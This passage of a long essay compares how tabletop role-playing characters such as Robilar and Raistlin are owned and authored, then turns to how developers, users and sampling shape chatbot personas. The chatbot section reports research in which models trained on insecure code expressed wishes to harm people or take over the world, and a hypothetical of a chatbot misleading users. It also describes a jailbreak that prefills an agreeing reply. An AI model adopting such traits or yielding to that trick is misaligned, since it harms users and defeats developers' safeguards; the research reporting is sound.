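At conventions, strangers often play pregenerated characters, which the organisers have written beforehand. Robilar seems to have become one of these. Leonard quotes from character descriptions that address the reader as "you", and Great Library of Greyhawk lists a tournament adventure from the 2000 Gen Con convention that describes Robilar in nearly the same words.

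This Robilar is an eighth-level lawful neutral fighter, aged 31, with a Strength of 21. The player learns that he is talkative, fights without regard for chivalry and rarely gives his word but keeps it when he does. The description also includes his opinions of his companions, such as that Mordenkainen "worries too much about the state of the world".

Suppose twenty tables play the same adventure at once, and Robilar has an 80% chance of surviving at each. The chance that he survives at all twenty is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and the chance that he dies at all of them is close to zero. By the end, he will almost certainly be dead at some tables and alive at others. He may also have deserted Mordenkainen at one table and died defending him at another.

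The instructions can pull players away from their habits, though they don't remove these differences. A letter writer in Polyhedron, the magazine of an association of organised players, argues that people who make their own characters keep choosing a comfortable type, which does nothing to broaden them as role-players. If the writer is right, twenty strangers with Robilar's sheet may play him more alike than they would play their own fighters.

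### What stays the same

A character might remain the same one after a change of player because it keeps its sheet, its remembered history, or its manner and values, or because the group or the owner recognizes it, and the cases support different answers.

| Case | Sheet | History | Manner and values | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordenkainen after 1985 | Different; Gygax kept his private | Shared in part | Similar in his main aim | TSR treats him as the same; Gygax keeps his own |
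| Robilar the traitor | Different | Shared until the betrayal | Different, according to Kuntz | TSR accepts him; its successor later doesn't |
| Bigby | New scores | Continuous | Changed from evil to neutral | Both players accept him |
| Wren with Ines | The same | Continuous, apart from what Ines doesn't know | In dispute | Everyone agrees that she is Wren |
| Dead Traveller character | Nearly the same | The career, without the death | Often new | The referee's decision |
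| Ars Magica grog | The same | Continuous | Varies with the player | The group accepts him |
| Robilar at Gen Con | The same at first | A shared past, then many outcomes | Similar at best | Each table accepts its own |

The character sheet is the weakest basis for saying that a character is still the same one under a new player. Bigby got new scores when he changed hands, and any character's scores change with experience. Two players could also copy the same numbers and have two different thieves. The best evidence for the sheet is Curley Greenleaf, a druid who had been "in limbo" for over twenty years because Gygax lost his sheet. But Gygax could still say that Curley had reached seventh level, so the loss only made Curley less convenient to play.

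A character's remembered history is an unreliable way to identify him, because people remember it differently. Great Library of Greyhawk compares four accounts of the day in 1973 when an iron golem turned Mordenkainen to stone. In an article from 1974, Bigby teleports away and comes back with help. In two accounts that Gygax gave in May 2003, the golem kills Bigby, but the rescuers differ, and so does the magic that restores Mordenkainen. If the remembered events made the character, Gygax would have had at least three Mordenkainens without giving him to anyone. A better test is whether each session continues from earlier ones, however badly people recall them. But that test can't be used to pick one of the twenty Robilars, since all of them continue from the same past.

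A character's first player tends to care about manner and values, but using them to test whether the character is still the same would rule out ordinary change. Bigby's reform was an achievement in the game because he was still Bigby afterwards. Alignment labels aren't a steady measure either. Kuntz's Robilar began as neutral, and a poster in *[Greyhawk] Rary* noticed that Kuntz apparently still had him as neutral in 1979, a year before TSR printed him as lawful evil. Gygax also remembered him turning lawful evil.

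Recognition fits everyday practice best. A grog is the same man because the group treats him as the same man, and Ines's Wren is Wren because nobody at the table took Wren for a different character. Recognition runs into trouble when the people who do the recognising disagree or change their minds. Robilar was officially the traitor for sixteen years, and then the official story changed so that the traitor had been Bilarro all along. A rights holder can make a new story official without changing whom the writers of 1991 had in mind.

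### Characters as things people make

That last point is close to the philosopher Amie Thomasson's theory. In *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999), she argues that fictional characters are created things that, like laws and symphonies, have no particular location. A character depends on its origin, so someone who independently invented a detective exactly like Sherlock Holmes would have created a second character. It also depends on copies of the stories and on people able to understand them, but it can survive the loss of any one copy. A character reappears in another writer's work only if that writer knows the original and intends to bring it into the new story.

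Thomasson was writing mainly about literature, so at a table the sheets, notes and players' memories would have to serve as the copies. Her account then explains why Curley outlasted his sheet and Bigby outlasted his old scores. It also implies that the 1991 storyline was about Robilar, whatever Kuntz thought of it, because its writers knew of him and meant to use him. The 2007 book introduced Bilarro and made him the culprit in the official history from then on.

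An obvious objection is that this gives one character contradictory properties. Robilar both betrayed Mordenkainen and never betrayed him, and he is both dead and alive at Gen Con. The critic says that since nothing can be both dead and alive, there must be many Robilars who share a name.

Thomasson can reply that a character doesn't die in the way a person does. Robilar really was created in 1972, but he is dead only according to what happened at a certain table. He can die at one table and live at another without contradiction, just as two newspapers can print different endings to the same serial. It follows that a writer who knew of Robilar and meant to use him could make him a baker or a coward, and the character would still be Robilar. A group that wants to know which version counts in its own game has to settle that separately.

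### "She would never do that"

Nadia's complaint makes sense only if the woman who spoke to the innkeeper was Wren. She predicts that someone with Wren's past and temperament wouldn't talk, and she also claims that Ines had no right to make her talk.

The prediction needs evidence, and Nadia has some. After Marek betrayed Wren in Nadia's solo game, Wren stopped telling anyone where she was going. Nadia hadn't told the group about this, so Ines's guess was reasonable. Ines had only seen a cheerful thief who laughs when she falls off walls. The others can now accept the betrayal and replay the conversation, or keep the conversation and let Nadia explain why Wren broke her habit.

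Anyone who knows a character well can predict what she would do, even when her own player decides otherwise. If Nadia herself had made Wren tell the innkeeper, Ines could have been just as surprised. Nadia could then have answered that Wren was lonely, and that would normally have settled the matter. Whoever holds authority over the character's decisions has the right to overrule the prediction, and Nadia had lent only part of that authority.

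Kuntz had no authority over the official story, but some evidence supports his account. In 2007 Gygax recalled that Mordenkainen used to adventure with Robilar and other lawful evil characters, and that they never attacked or even threatened him, though he added that Mordenkainen always took a strong henchman along. The official story was a poor guide to how Kuntz had played Robilar in the 1970s, but Robilar could still have fallen out with his friend later in life.

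Rary's case shows that the complaint can arise even when nobody has played the character for long. Blume had played him only briefly, for the sake of a pun. First-level wizards had the title "Medium", so he could be Medium Rary. Mona still found the betrayal out of character, since the most intelligent wizard in the Circle would hardly choose to imitate rulers who had failed. Another poster cited the book to argue that Rary had studied those rulers to avoid their mistakes, and that his temperament had changed slowly. Both were arguing from published text, as readers of a novel might.

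The owner has authority only over the published version of a character. In 1997, Kuntz answered a message from Scott Casper, who reported that Tenser, one of the wizards Rary had killed, was still alive in Casper's own campaign. Kuntz didn't object. He wrote that any good Dungeon Master should depart from the published pattern and create something of his own. By that standard, a Dungeon Master could make Robilar a traitor again, and Kuntz could object only that this seemed out of character for Robilar.

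## Raistlin Majere and theories of joint authorship

Kuntz had played Robilar since the second session of the game, so nobody doubted where that character came from. The origin of the wizard Raistlin Majere is more complicated. Raistlin, who has golden skin and hourglass eyes, is the best-known character in Dragonlance, a series of adventures and novels that TSR began publishing in 1984. A designer, a novelist and a colleague with a background in theatre all helped create him, and the written rules and the dice probably influenced him too. Philosophers of art have debated similar cases, mostly in film, and have proposed different tests for distinguishing an author from someone who only helped.

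### An evening in Lake Geneva

Tracy Hickman worked on Dragonlance as a designer at TSR and wrote the novels with Margaret Weis. In *Dragonlance*, an account on his website, he says the project began as a series of linked adventure modules, which are printed adventures for a game master to run. TSR thought of the novels as a secondary product that might bring in a little extra money. Hickman rejects the belief, held by many readers, that the novels are write-ups of the writers' own games.

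TSR's designers had to spend Thursday afternoons testing games by trying to break the rules and noticing where play dragged, and they often held more tests after work. When the first Dragonlance module was ready, Hickman ran it one evening as Dungeon Master in his family's two-bedroom flat in Lake Geneva, Wisconsin. Weis was there. Douglas Niles, another designer, played Flint, and Terry Phillips, a friend from Utah who also worked for TSR, played Raistlin.

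Phillips spoke Raistlin's lines in a raspy whisper. Hickman found it menacing and remembers that the room went silent whenever Phillips used it, because everyone had to listen hard. Weis noticed this too and concluded that the whisper suited the character's background, and that Raistlin would realise its effect on people and use it to control them.

Hickman was so intrigued by the performance that he created an innocent and slightly repellent gully dwarf named Bupu for Raistlin to play against. Raistlin cast a charm spell on her, and it worked far too well. Weis saw that Bupu's innocence made Raistlin's cynicism stand out. Hickman says these two portrayals fundamentally shaped the novels, although he and Weis did not transcribe the sessions, which he thinks make poor stories.

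Most of this comes from Hickman, writing long afterwards. He was in the room, so he is a good source for the whisper and for Bupu, but he reports Weis's thoughts second-hand. In Aims Review's *Aims Creative Writing Club interviews author Margaret Weis* (2016), Weis confirms that she met Hickman at TSR and began writing the books with him there. Raistlin must have existed in some form before Phillips played him, presumably in the team's design for the module, but Hickman doesn't mention who chose his ability scores. A reader who replied to Hickman's account credits Phillips with creating one of the game's most enduring wizards.

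### Four theories

That reader's compliment fits the theory of Berys Gaut, a philosopher of film who holds that a significant artistic contribution is enough to make someone a coauthor. In *Cinematic authorship*, Gaut (2010) argues that any traditional film with more than one person in the key production roles has several authors. *Film Authorship and the Role of the Cinematographer*, a thesis that defends a similar view, recounts his example of an actor delivering a line. An actor can say the same words in many ways, and each way changes the film. The director may approve the result, but the expression comes from the actor. Gaut concludes that supervising other people's artistic work doesn't make the director its only author.

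Paisley Livingston's theory is more demanding. He defines an author as someone who intentionally makes an utterance, meaning any action intended to express or communicate something. For joint authorship, he draws on Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention. Each person must intend that they make the work together through plans that mesh. The plans don't have to match in every detail, but it must be possible to carry them all out. Everyone must also know that the others have these intentions.

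Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, adds that on Livingston's account the shared intention must make each person at least partly responsible for the work. This is why a technician who helps an artist make a print isn't a coauthor. The technician's intentions about ink and pressure stand in for the artist's own.

Tollefsen and Bacharach (2010), in *We Did It*, think Gaut's theory is too permissive because it can't distinguish coauthors from mere contributors. They also reject Bratman's theory as a basis for coauthorship, and turn to Margaret Gilbert's. For Gilbert, people act together when they are jointly committed to doing something "as a body", so that their actions resemble those of a single agent. A member of the group need not personally intend the result. Suppose five people agree to paint a mural and one votes against a blue sky. She doesn't want to paint one, but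 she is still committed to it with the others. Tollefsen and Bacharach make such a commitment the condition for coauthorship, and think the group itself is sometimes the author.

Darren Hudson Hick (2014) holds that an author has ultimate responsibility for a work's form and content, and that this responsibility comes from the power to select and arrange elements as parts of that work. He distinguishes multiply authored works from coauthored ones. An encyclopedia is multiply authored because each entry is a separate unit and its writer answers only for that entry, even if all the writers have jointly committed to producing the encyclopedia. An article that Hick writes with a colleague is coauthored because nobody can remove one person's share and leave a unified whole, and both writers answer for all of it.

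Hick tests the rival theories on *Micro*, a thriller by Michael Crichton and Richard Preston. Crichton left the novel unfinished when he died in 2008, and Preston completed it for publication in 2011. Because Preston took on the book only after Crichton's death, the two could not have had a joint commitment or meshing plans that each knew about. Hick argues that the leading views therefore imply either that Crichton isn't an author of *Micro* or that he is an author but not a coauthor. He finds both answers counterintuitive. His own distinction allows both men to be coauthors, because two people can have the power to select and arrange without having met, and *Micro* is one continuous story rather than a collection of signed parts.

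The example has a weakness, because it is hard to see how Crichton could be responsible for chapters he never read. He could be responsible for starting a story that would need chapters of roughly that kind, but this is less than the responsibility for the whole that Hick and his colleague share. Anton Killin, as well as Bacharach and Tollefsen, disputed Hick's account of coauthorship, and Hick replied in *The Co‐Author Is Dead; Long Live the Co‐Author* (2015).

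### Applying the theories to Raistlin

Whether Phillips is an author depends on which work is meant, because the module, the evening's play and the novels are three different works and he had a different relation to each. Gaut holds that the audience of an interactive film are not among its authors, although they coauthor its instances, the particular versions produced when people use it. If a module is like an interactive film, Phillips coauthored one instance of the first Dragonlance adventure but was not an author of the adventure itself.

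The table gives verdicts for the evening and the novels.

| | Gaut | Livingston | Tollefsen and Bacharach | Hick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips, for the evening's play | Yes | Yes, if the group meant to make a story | Yes, as one of the group | Yes |
| Phillips, for the novels | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Hickman and Weis, for the novels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The designers of the rules, for the novels | Doubtful | No | No | No |
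| The dice, for either | No | No | No | No |

Hickman's group had met to test a product, and people looking for faults in a game may not share an intention to create anything. On Livingston's theory, the session could then have no joint authors. But testing the rules didn't require Phillips's sinister voice or the dwarf Hickman invented to go with it. Each was building on what the other had just done, which looks like their plans meshing as they played.

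Joint commitment is easier to find, since people who sit down to play normally expect each other to keep to the game. If they do, Niles was as much a coauthor of the evening as Phillips, even during a scene in which Flint did nothing. That seems acceptable for the session as a whole but odd for Raistlin. Tollefsen and Bacharach were writing about whole works, and a character is only part of one.

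Coauthorship is the better description under Hick's distinction, though the case could go either way at first sight. Phillips chose the whisper and Hickman chose Bupu, so their contributions look as separate as two entries in an encyclopedia. But nobody could take out one performance and leave the other intact. Without Raistlin, Bupu would have had nobody to adore, and Hickman would probably not have thought of her.

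The theories disagree about the novels. Phillips's whisper was an artistic contribution and, by Hickman's account, a very important one. If a significant artistic contribution is sufficient, Phillips has a fair claim to be a coauthor of the Raistlin whom readers know, though he wrote none of the books' text. Gaut's distinction between films and novels or the texts of plays weakens the claim. An actor's performance is part of the finished film, while readers of a Dragonlance novel get Phillips's whisper only through Weis and Hickman's description.

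A novelist might also borrow a stammer from a stranger on a train without making the stranger her coauthor. Gaut's theory seems too generous in such cases. Unlike the stranger, Phillips was deliberately inventing a way for Raistlin to speak. Unlike the print technician, he wasn't carrying out anyone else's idea, since nobody had asked him for a whisper. Because he fits neither of these usual examples of a mere contributor, the choice of theory matters more in his case than in most.

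The other three theories exclude Phillips because they require more than a contribution. Livingston's theory requires shared plans for the novels, and Tollefsen and Bacharach's requires a commitment to write them together. Nothing in Hickman's account suggests that Phillips had either. Hick's theory requires the power to make something part of the work. Phillips lacked that power, since he could not have stopped Weis and Hickman from giving Raistlin a booming voice.

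Hick can therefore accept Crichton and reject Phillips, although both made their contributions before others finished the book. Crichton chose his material as part of a novel, while Phillips chose a voice for a game, and Weis and Hickman later chose that voice for another work. Weis also changed the character by giving Raistlin a reason for the sound Phillips supplied, as far as Hickman reports. Raistlin whispers because he has learned that people will lean in to hear him, which makes him more calculating than if he merely sounded sinister.

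Phillips later wrote about Raistlin in a gamebook, *The Soulforge*, and he is an author of that book on any of the four theories. In 1998 Weis published a novel with the same title about Raistlin's childhood and training, and according to the encyclopedia entry *The Soulforge*, she acknowledged the gamebook. Writers usually acknowledge people who helped but are not coauthors. According to the same entry, Raistlin's magical test in the novel conflicts with an account in an earlier Dragonlance book. Weis could evidently set aside parts of Raistlin's published history, which is the kind of power Hick has in mind.

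The designers of the rules had less to do with the novels than Phillips did. In Advanced Dungeons & Dragons, wizards are physically weak and forget each spell once they have cast it, and Raistlin has both limitations. The designers wrote those rules years earlier for every wizard in every group's game. Hammer would call them primary authors, but only because they built what other people later used. They had no plan or commitment involving Raistlin, and a novelist can drop a rule whenever it gets in the way. They have a slight claim on Gaut's theory, since the forgetting of spells is an artistic idea that ended up in the novels. But inventing a convention that many writers use probably doesn't make someone a coauthor of every book that contains it.

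### Could dice or rules be authors?

A die may have helped to bring Raistlin and Bupu together. The victim of a charm spell normally gets a saving throw, a die roll to resist the spell. Hickman doesn't mention a roll, but if Bupu had needed a 17 or higher on a twenty-sided die, she would have had a 20% chance of resisting. If she had resisted, there might have been no relationship for Weis to notice. Such a roll would have made as much difference to the novels as many of the people in the room did.

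A die would not be an author under any of these theories. It can't intend anything, so it fails Livingston's test, and it can't commit itself to a group. Gaut's authors are artists with roles in making the work, and a die is not an artist. Hick ties the power to select to responsibility, and no one can hold a die responsible for what it selects, even when a group uses it to choose among results. The printed rules fail for the same reasons, and any intentions behind them belong to the people who wrote them.

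This leaves open whether anyone authors what the dice produce. When Wren fell off the garden wall, nobody had intended it. Trogdon's comparison of the theories suggests two ways to deal with this.

One approach is to require an intention about the result. On Livingston's account, as Trogdon describes it, an author intends to make a certain kind of work with certain artistic properties. Tom and Nadia did not intend the fall, but they did intend to make an exciting story about a thief, and an author doesn't have to intend every detail. Trogdon mentions that a poem may contain anagrams its author never planned. They are still part of her poem, and in the same way the fall could be part of a story that Tom and Nadia made together.

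The other is to require an intention about the procedure. On the account that Trogdon develops from Tollefsen and Bacharach's work, an author intends to make something by way of "certain substantive processes or procedures". A procedure is substantive only if people could make that kind of work without it. Squeezing paint onto the canvas straight from the tube counts for a painting, but simply using paint doesn't, because every painter has to. Rolling dice should count for a role-playing game, since some groups play without them. Nadia and Tom agreed to let a roll settle whether Wren got over the wall, so both authored the fall, though neither chose it.

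Artists who use chance have long relied on something like this. In 1951 the American composer John Cage wrote *Music of Changes*, a piano piece, by tossing coins to choose sounds, durations and loudness levels from charts he had prepared. He could not predict the notes, but people credit the piece to him alone because he drew up the charts, decided what the coins would settle and accepted the results.

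The comparison with Cage is inexact because he did alone what several people do in a role-playing game. Marc Miller drew up Traveller's career tables, but each group decides to use them and each player interprets her own rolls. If adopting the procedure makes someone the author of its results, the group has the best claim. Miller is still the author of the tables and of the episodes written into them, as Cage was of his charts.

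Some works may have no author. Trogdon's example is *Casino Royale*, the 1967 spoof of the James Bond films. It had twelve screenwriters, and its seven directors were told not to communicate with each other. The producer, Charles Feldman, admitted that he had lost track of what the crew had filmed. Trogdon argues that the directors may never have committed to making a film together, and that some may only have wanted to fulfil their contracts and protect their reputations. Feldman did intend to make a film, but Trogdon doesn't think that hiring everyone makes a producer ultimately responsible for the result.

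*Film Authorship and the Role of the Cinematographer* takes the opposite view, that films like *Casino Royale* have many authors rather than none. The disagreement is about whether an author must be responsible for the whole film or only for part of it. If someone must be responsible for the whole, Trogdon seems right that *Casino Royale* has no author, though each director could still be the author of the section he shot. Trogdon also considers a stricter theory, drawn from the philosopher Christy Mag Uidhir, which requires someone to intend each of the properties that make a thing a comic or a film. Hardly anyone intends all of them, so most art would have no author, which is a good reason to think the theory is too strict.

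Most role-playing groups are better coordinated than the makers of *Casino Royale* were. The players are usually in one room, hear what everyone says and can object to it. Even when dice determine much of what happens, the people at the table normally know that they are making something together.

### Emergent authorship

Celia Pearce's idea of "emergent authorship", from *Role-Play, Improvisation, and Emergent Authorship*, starts from the bottom-up process of play instead of from individuals. Bupu's relationship with Raistlin is an example. Phillips's whisper prompted Hickman to invent her, the charm spell gave her a reason to follow Raistlin, and Weis saw a contrast between the two that nobody had planned. The relationship is therefore hard to explain with a theory that bases authorship on one person's intention.

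Pearce also uses an idea from the theatre scholar Richard Schechner, who describes a performer in a role as "not me, not not me". On this view, the character is a hybrid of the performer and the fictional person. This fits the whisper better than attributing it to either Phillips or Raistlin alone, because Phillips didn't normally talk that way and Raistlin presumably had no voice until Phillips gave him one that evening.

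The evening's story emerged from a process that included Phillips, Hickman, Niles and any dice they rolled. Pearce's account gives no reason to credit Phillips more than Niles for Raistlin, or to leave out the dice. It also doesn't explain why Weis and Hickman could decide that the novels' Raistlin would keep the whisper, while Phillips could not. The account fits the novels less well than the game, because writers who plan and revise a book can remove anything unexpected that they don't like.

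Pearce might answer that she is describing how such stories come about and doesn't need to pick out individuals. Her account would then be compatible with the four theories. Bupu could have emerged from the play of several people and still have Hickman as her author, since he made her up and decided how she behaved.

### The legal test

Courts have to settle the question of authorship because someone has to own the copyright. In *Gaiman v. McFarlane* (Posner, 2004), a US federal appeals court had to decide who owned two comic-book characters. Todd McFarlane, who drew and published the comic *Spawn*, hired Neil Gaiman in 1992 under an oral contract to write one issue. Gaiman introduced three characters, described them and wrote their dialogue, and McFarlane drew them. McFarlane later accepted that Gaiman was joint owner of one, a warrior angel called Angela, but argued that Gaiman had contributed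 only ideas to the other two, which copyright doesn't protect.

The usual rule favoured McFarlane, because a joint author's contribution must normally qualify for copyright by itself. Posner made an exception for people who set out to create a character together in a mixed medium such as comics. One of the disputed characters, Count Nicholas Cogliostro, began as Gaiman's description of a grubby old man who knows more than he should. That may have been a stock character, which nobody can own. Once he had a name, speech and a face a little like Moses's, drawn by McFarlane, he was distinctive enough to protect. Posner thought it would be paradoxical if the finished character qualified for copyright but neither man could claim him because neither contribution qualified by itself. He judged their contributions about equal and held that they owned the character jointly.

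Phillips would have a harder time than Gaiman claiming joint authorship. Posner warned that someone who merely suggests "you need a medieval Spawn" is not a joint author, and Phillips's whisper may be closer to that than to Gaiman's script. *Authorship Nonsense* (Litman, 2026) explains that American copyright law defines a joint work by the contributors' intention, at the time, to merge their contributions into a single whole. Phillips was taking part in a playtest and may not have been thinking about a novel.

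Even people who knowingly help with a finished work can fail to qualify as joint authors. Elliott's *Authorship in the AI Age* describes *Thomson v. Larson*, in which a dramaturge, a literary adviser in the theatre, had helped shape a play's plot and structure. The court treated her as an editor and refused her joint authorship. Litman argues that American judges tend to prefer a single author and have developed rules that disregard inconvenient collaborators.

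Unrecorded play faces a more basic obstacle, because American copyright begins only when someone fixes a work in a tangible form, such as writing or a recording. If Nadia and Tom talk for four hours and nobody records it, copyright protects nothing they created, however original Wren may be. Nadia's notes and a recording of the session could both qualify, but copyright would cover only the expression in them, so another writer could still use the general idea of a barefoot thief from the harbour. Phillips's whisper apparently went unrecorded, and the first fixed version a court could examine might well be Weis and Hickman's prose.

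The legal author may also be someone who contributed nothing creative. Litman explains that when an employee creates a work as part of the job, American law treats the employer as its author. Hickman, Weis and Phillips all worked for TSR. If Weis and Hickman wrote the early novels as part of their jobs, TSR was legally the author.

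## How developer, user and sampling shape a chatbot persona

Employees of one company created most of what readers know about Raistlin. A company also shapes a chatbot persona, but so do the writing of many strangers, the user's messages and chance. These influences come in a fairly regular order.

| Step | Who or what decides | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The people who wrote the training text, and the developer who collected it | A stock of characters the model can imitate |
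| Post-training | The developer | A default character, usually called the Assistant |
| Written specification | The developer | A description of what the Assistant should be like |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business or hobbyist using the model | A name, a job or limits for particular conversations |
| The user's messages | The user | A subject, a tone and sometimes a new role |
| Sampling | A random draw, at settings someone has chosen | One wording out of many possible ones |

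### From predicted text to the Assistant

A language model uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts a vast body of human writing well. That writing is full of people, so predicting it means keeping track of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model completing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to somehow represent what Linda knows and what David wants.

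This ability is enough to make a crude chatbot. The developer lays out the text as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant", and the model predicts the Assistant's next lines. An early method from 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful answer the most likely continuation. Developers now also post-train the model, using many such dialogues to make accurate, thoughtful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely.

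Developers also write down what they want the Assistant to be like, as Anthropic does for its Claude models in a document called Claude's constitution. On the company's site, Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which post-training then draws out. The existing archetypes are a problem because fictional AIs include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory, so a developer who wants the Assistant to be comfortable with these things has to describe that attitude.

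A model can learn a behaviour from a description alone. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Many conversations also begin with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. It can be as short as "You are a debugger".

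### One character among many

Marks and colleagues argue for a persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, someone who understands the Assistant's traits can predict much of what the chatbot will do. They think it is reasonable to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would with a character in a story, but are more cautious about attributing any to the language model itself. They credit the general idea to others, who had proposed versions of it since 2022.

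On the persona selection account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Support for this account comes from an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples were evidence that the Assistant is malicious too. Researchers can prevent this wider effect by changing the examples so that the user asks for insecure code, because the Assistant then writes it only to fulfill the request.

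The models' internal activity provides further evidence. Researchers can identify features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea, and strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that became more active after this kind of harmful training and strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. The training therefore seems to have moved the Assistant toward a type of character the model could already portray.

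This evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features left over from pretraining could be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would mostly find the old ones. The theory is also hard to refute with examples of odd behaviour, because it can treat them as failed attempts to portray a character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the answer was yes, began its reply with no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. People rarely talk like that, but Marks and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the model was trying to portray a believable character and failing.

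It is an open question whether anything besides the Assistant character acts as an agent. One view is that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims. A third possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a developer trains a knowledgeable chatbot to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could portray a well-informed character, Alice, who lies about them. It could also portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the chatbot would mislead its users even though neither character had lied.

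Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and asks for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across 50 variants, it tended to favour the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the version without post-training usually gave each result about a 50% chance. It is hard to tell whether post-training gave the model itself preferences or the Assistant's preferences leaked into other text the model produces.

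### A random draw for every token

The model computes a score for each possible next token, and software still has to pick one. It turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / [exp(*s*₁ / *T*) + exp(*s*₂ / *T*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ / *T*)]

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *n* is the number of possible tokens, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the higher scores dominate.

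Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a retired sailor, and the text has reached "I gave up the sea after the". Only three words can come next: "storm" with a score of 2, "war" with 1 and "wedding" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance of "storm" is 7.39/11.11, or 67%. That chance rises at lower temperatures and falls at higher ones. Two of the rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

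| Temperature | "storm" | "war" | "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing the output of language models, describes running the same prompt at six temperatures from 0 to 2. At 2, the output starts to include quite unlikely words. Some software also removes low-scoring tokens before the draw, which could leave "wedding" with no chance.

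Suppose the draw at a temperature of 1 produces "wedding", as it would about one time in eleven. The model then computes every later token from text that includes this word. If the user asks whose wedding it was, the model has to invent a couple, and it may give the sailor a wife who hated his long absences. The draw made this wife, who had been improbable, quite likely. If it had produced "storm" instead, the same model, prompt and user might have produced a man who can't sleep on windy nights. Neither the developer nor the user chose between these two men, although the developer's training made both plausible and the user could still ask for a different story.

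People who want to get around a chatbot's restrictions exploit this dependence on earlier text. Marks and colleagues note that if someone begins the Assistant's reply with a cheerful agreement to help, the model will most likely go on to help, even if the Assistant would normally have refused.

### Secrets that nobody has chosen

The sailor's reason for leaving the sea became a fact when it entered the text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) had already considered whether a persona can have facts about it that the text doesn't yet contain. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they used the game of twenty questions as an example. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but they argued that a chatbot commits to no object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. A user can check this by asking what the object was and then regenerating the reply. The chatbot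 will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They thought that a conversation likewise narrows the range of characters a persona could be without ever settling on one. They were writing mainly about models without post-training, and they noted in a footnote that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily solve the problem.

In a later version of the game, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or one of ten other items. Another model then asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with other items, and most of the models tested changed their answer at least once in every game. Luo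 and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift, which would make it hard to give a persona stable traits.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers a simpler explanation, that there was no hidden choice to drift. Shkolnikov gave two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained identical text, so each model was in the same state every time, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers ranged over all ten options. When the text stated a secret choice from the start, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a third version, an option was drawn at random and written into the text, and the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of cases.

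In the same way, once a random draw had settled a choice, the models gave reasons for whatever it had produced, so a persona's explanation of its actions may be invented. A persona can still have character before it speaks, since training can make an Assistant reliably polite even if the conversation never mentions politeness. But the sailor can't have a secret specific to this conversation unless something has recorded it.

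Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a version of this. Suppose a chatbot has to keep a secret word, and the guesses so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz". If the player now guesses A, the correct reply depends on the word. But a chatbot that has only the public conversation has the same text in both cases, so its reply probabilities are also the same, and it can't be reliably right in both. The proof doesn't apply to a program that uses "jazz" in every game.

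Baldelli and colleagues also tested four models in 50 games each. When the models could see only the public conversation, they kept a word secret and stuck to it in 2% to 12% of games. When they could also see their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%. A short private note that the software updated each turn worked about as well. Standard chat services at the time discarded hidden reasoning between turns, so a persona's ability to keep a secret depended partly on how a company had built the service.

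### How far a user can move the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's character can move from its default. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged each model's internal activity during its answers for each role. These averages differed most along a scale from fantastical roles, such as bards and ghosts, to businesslike ones, such as reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at the businesslike end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

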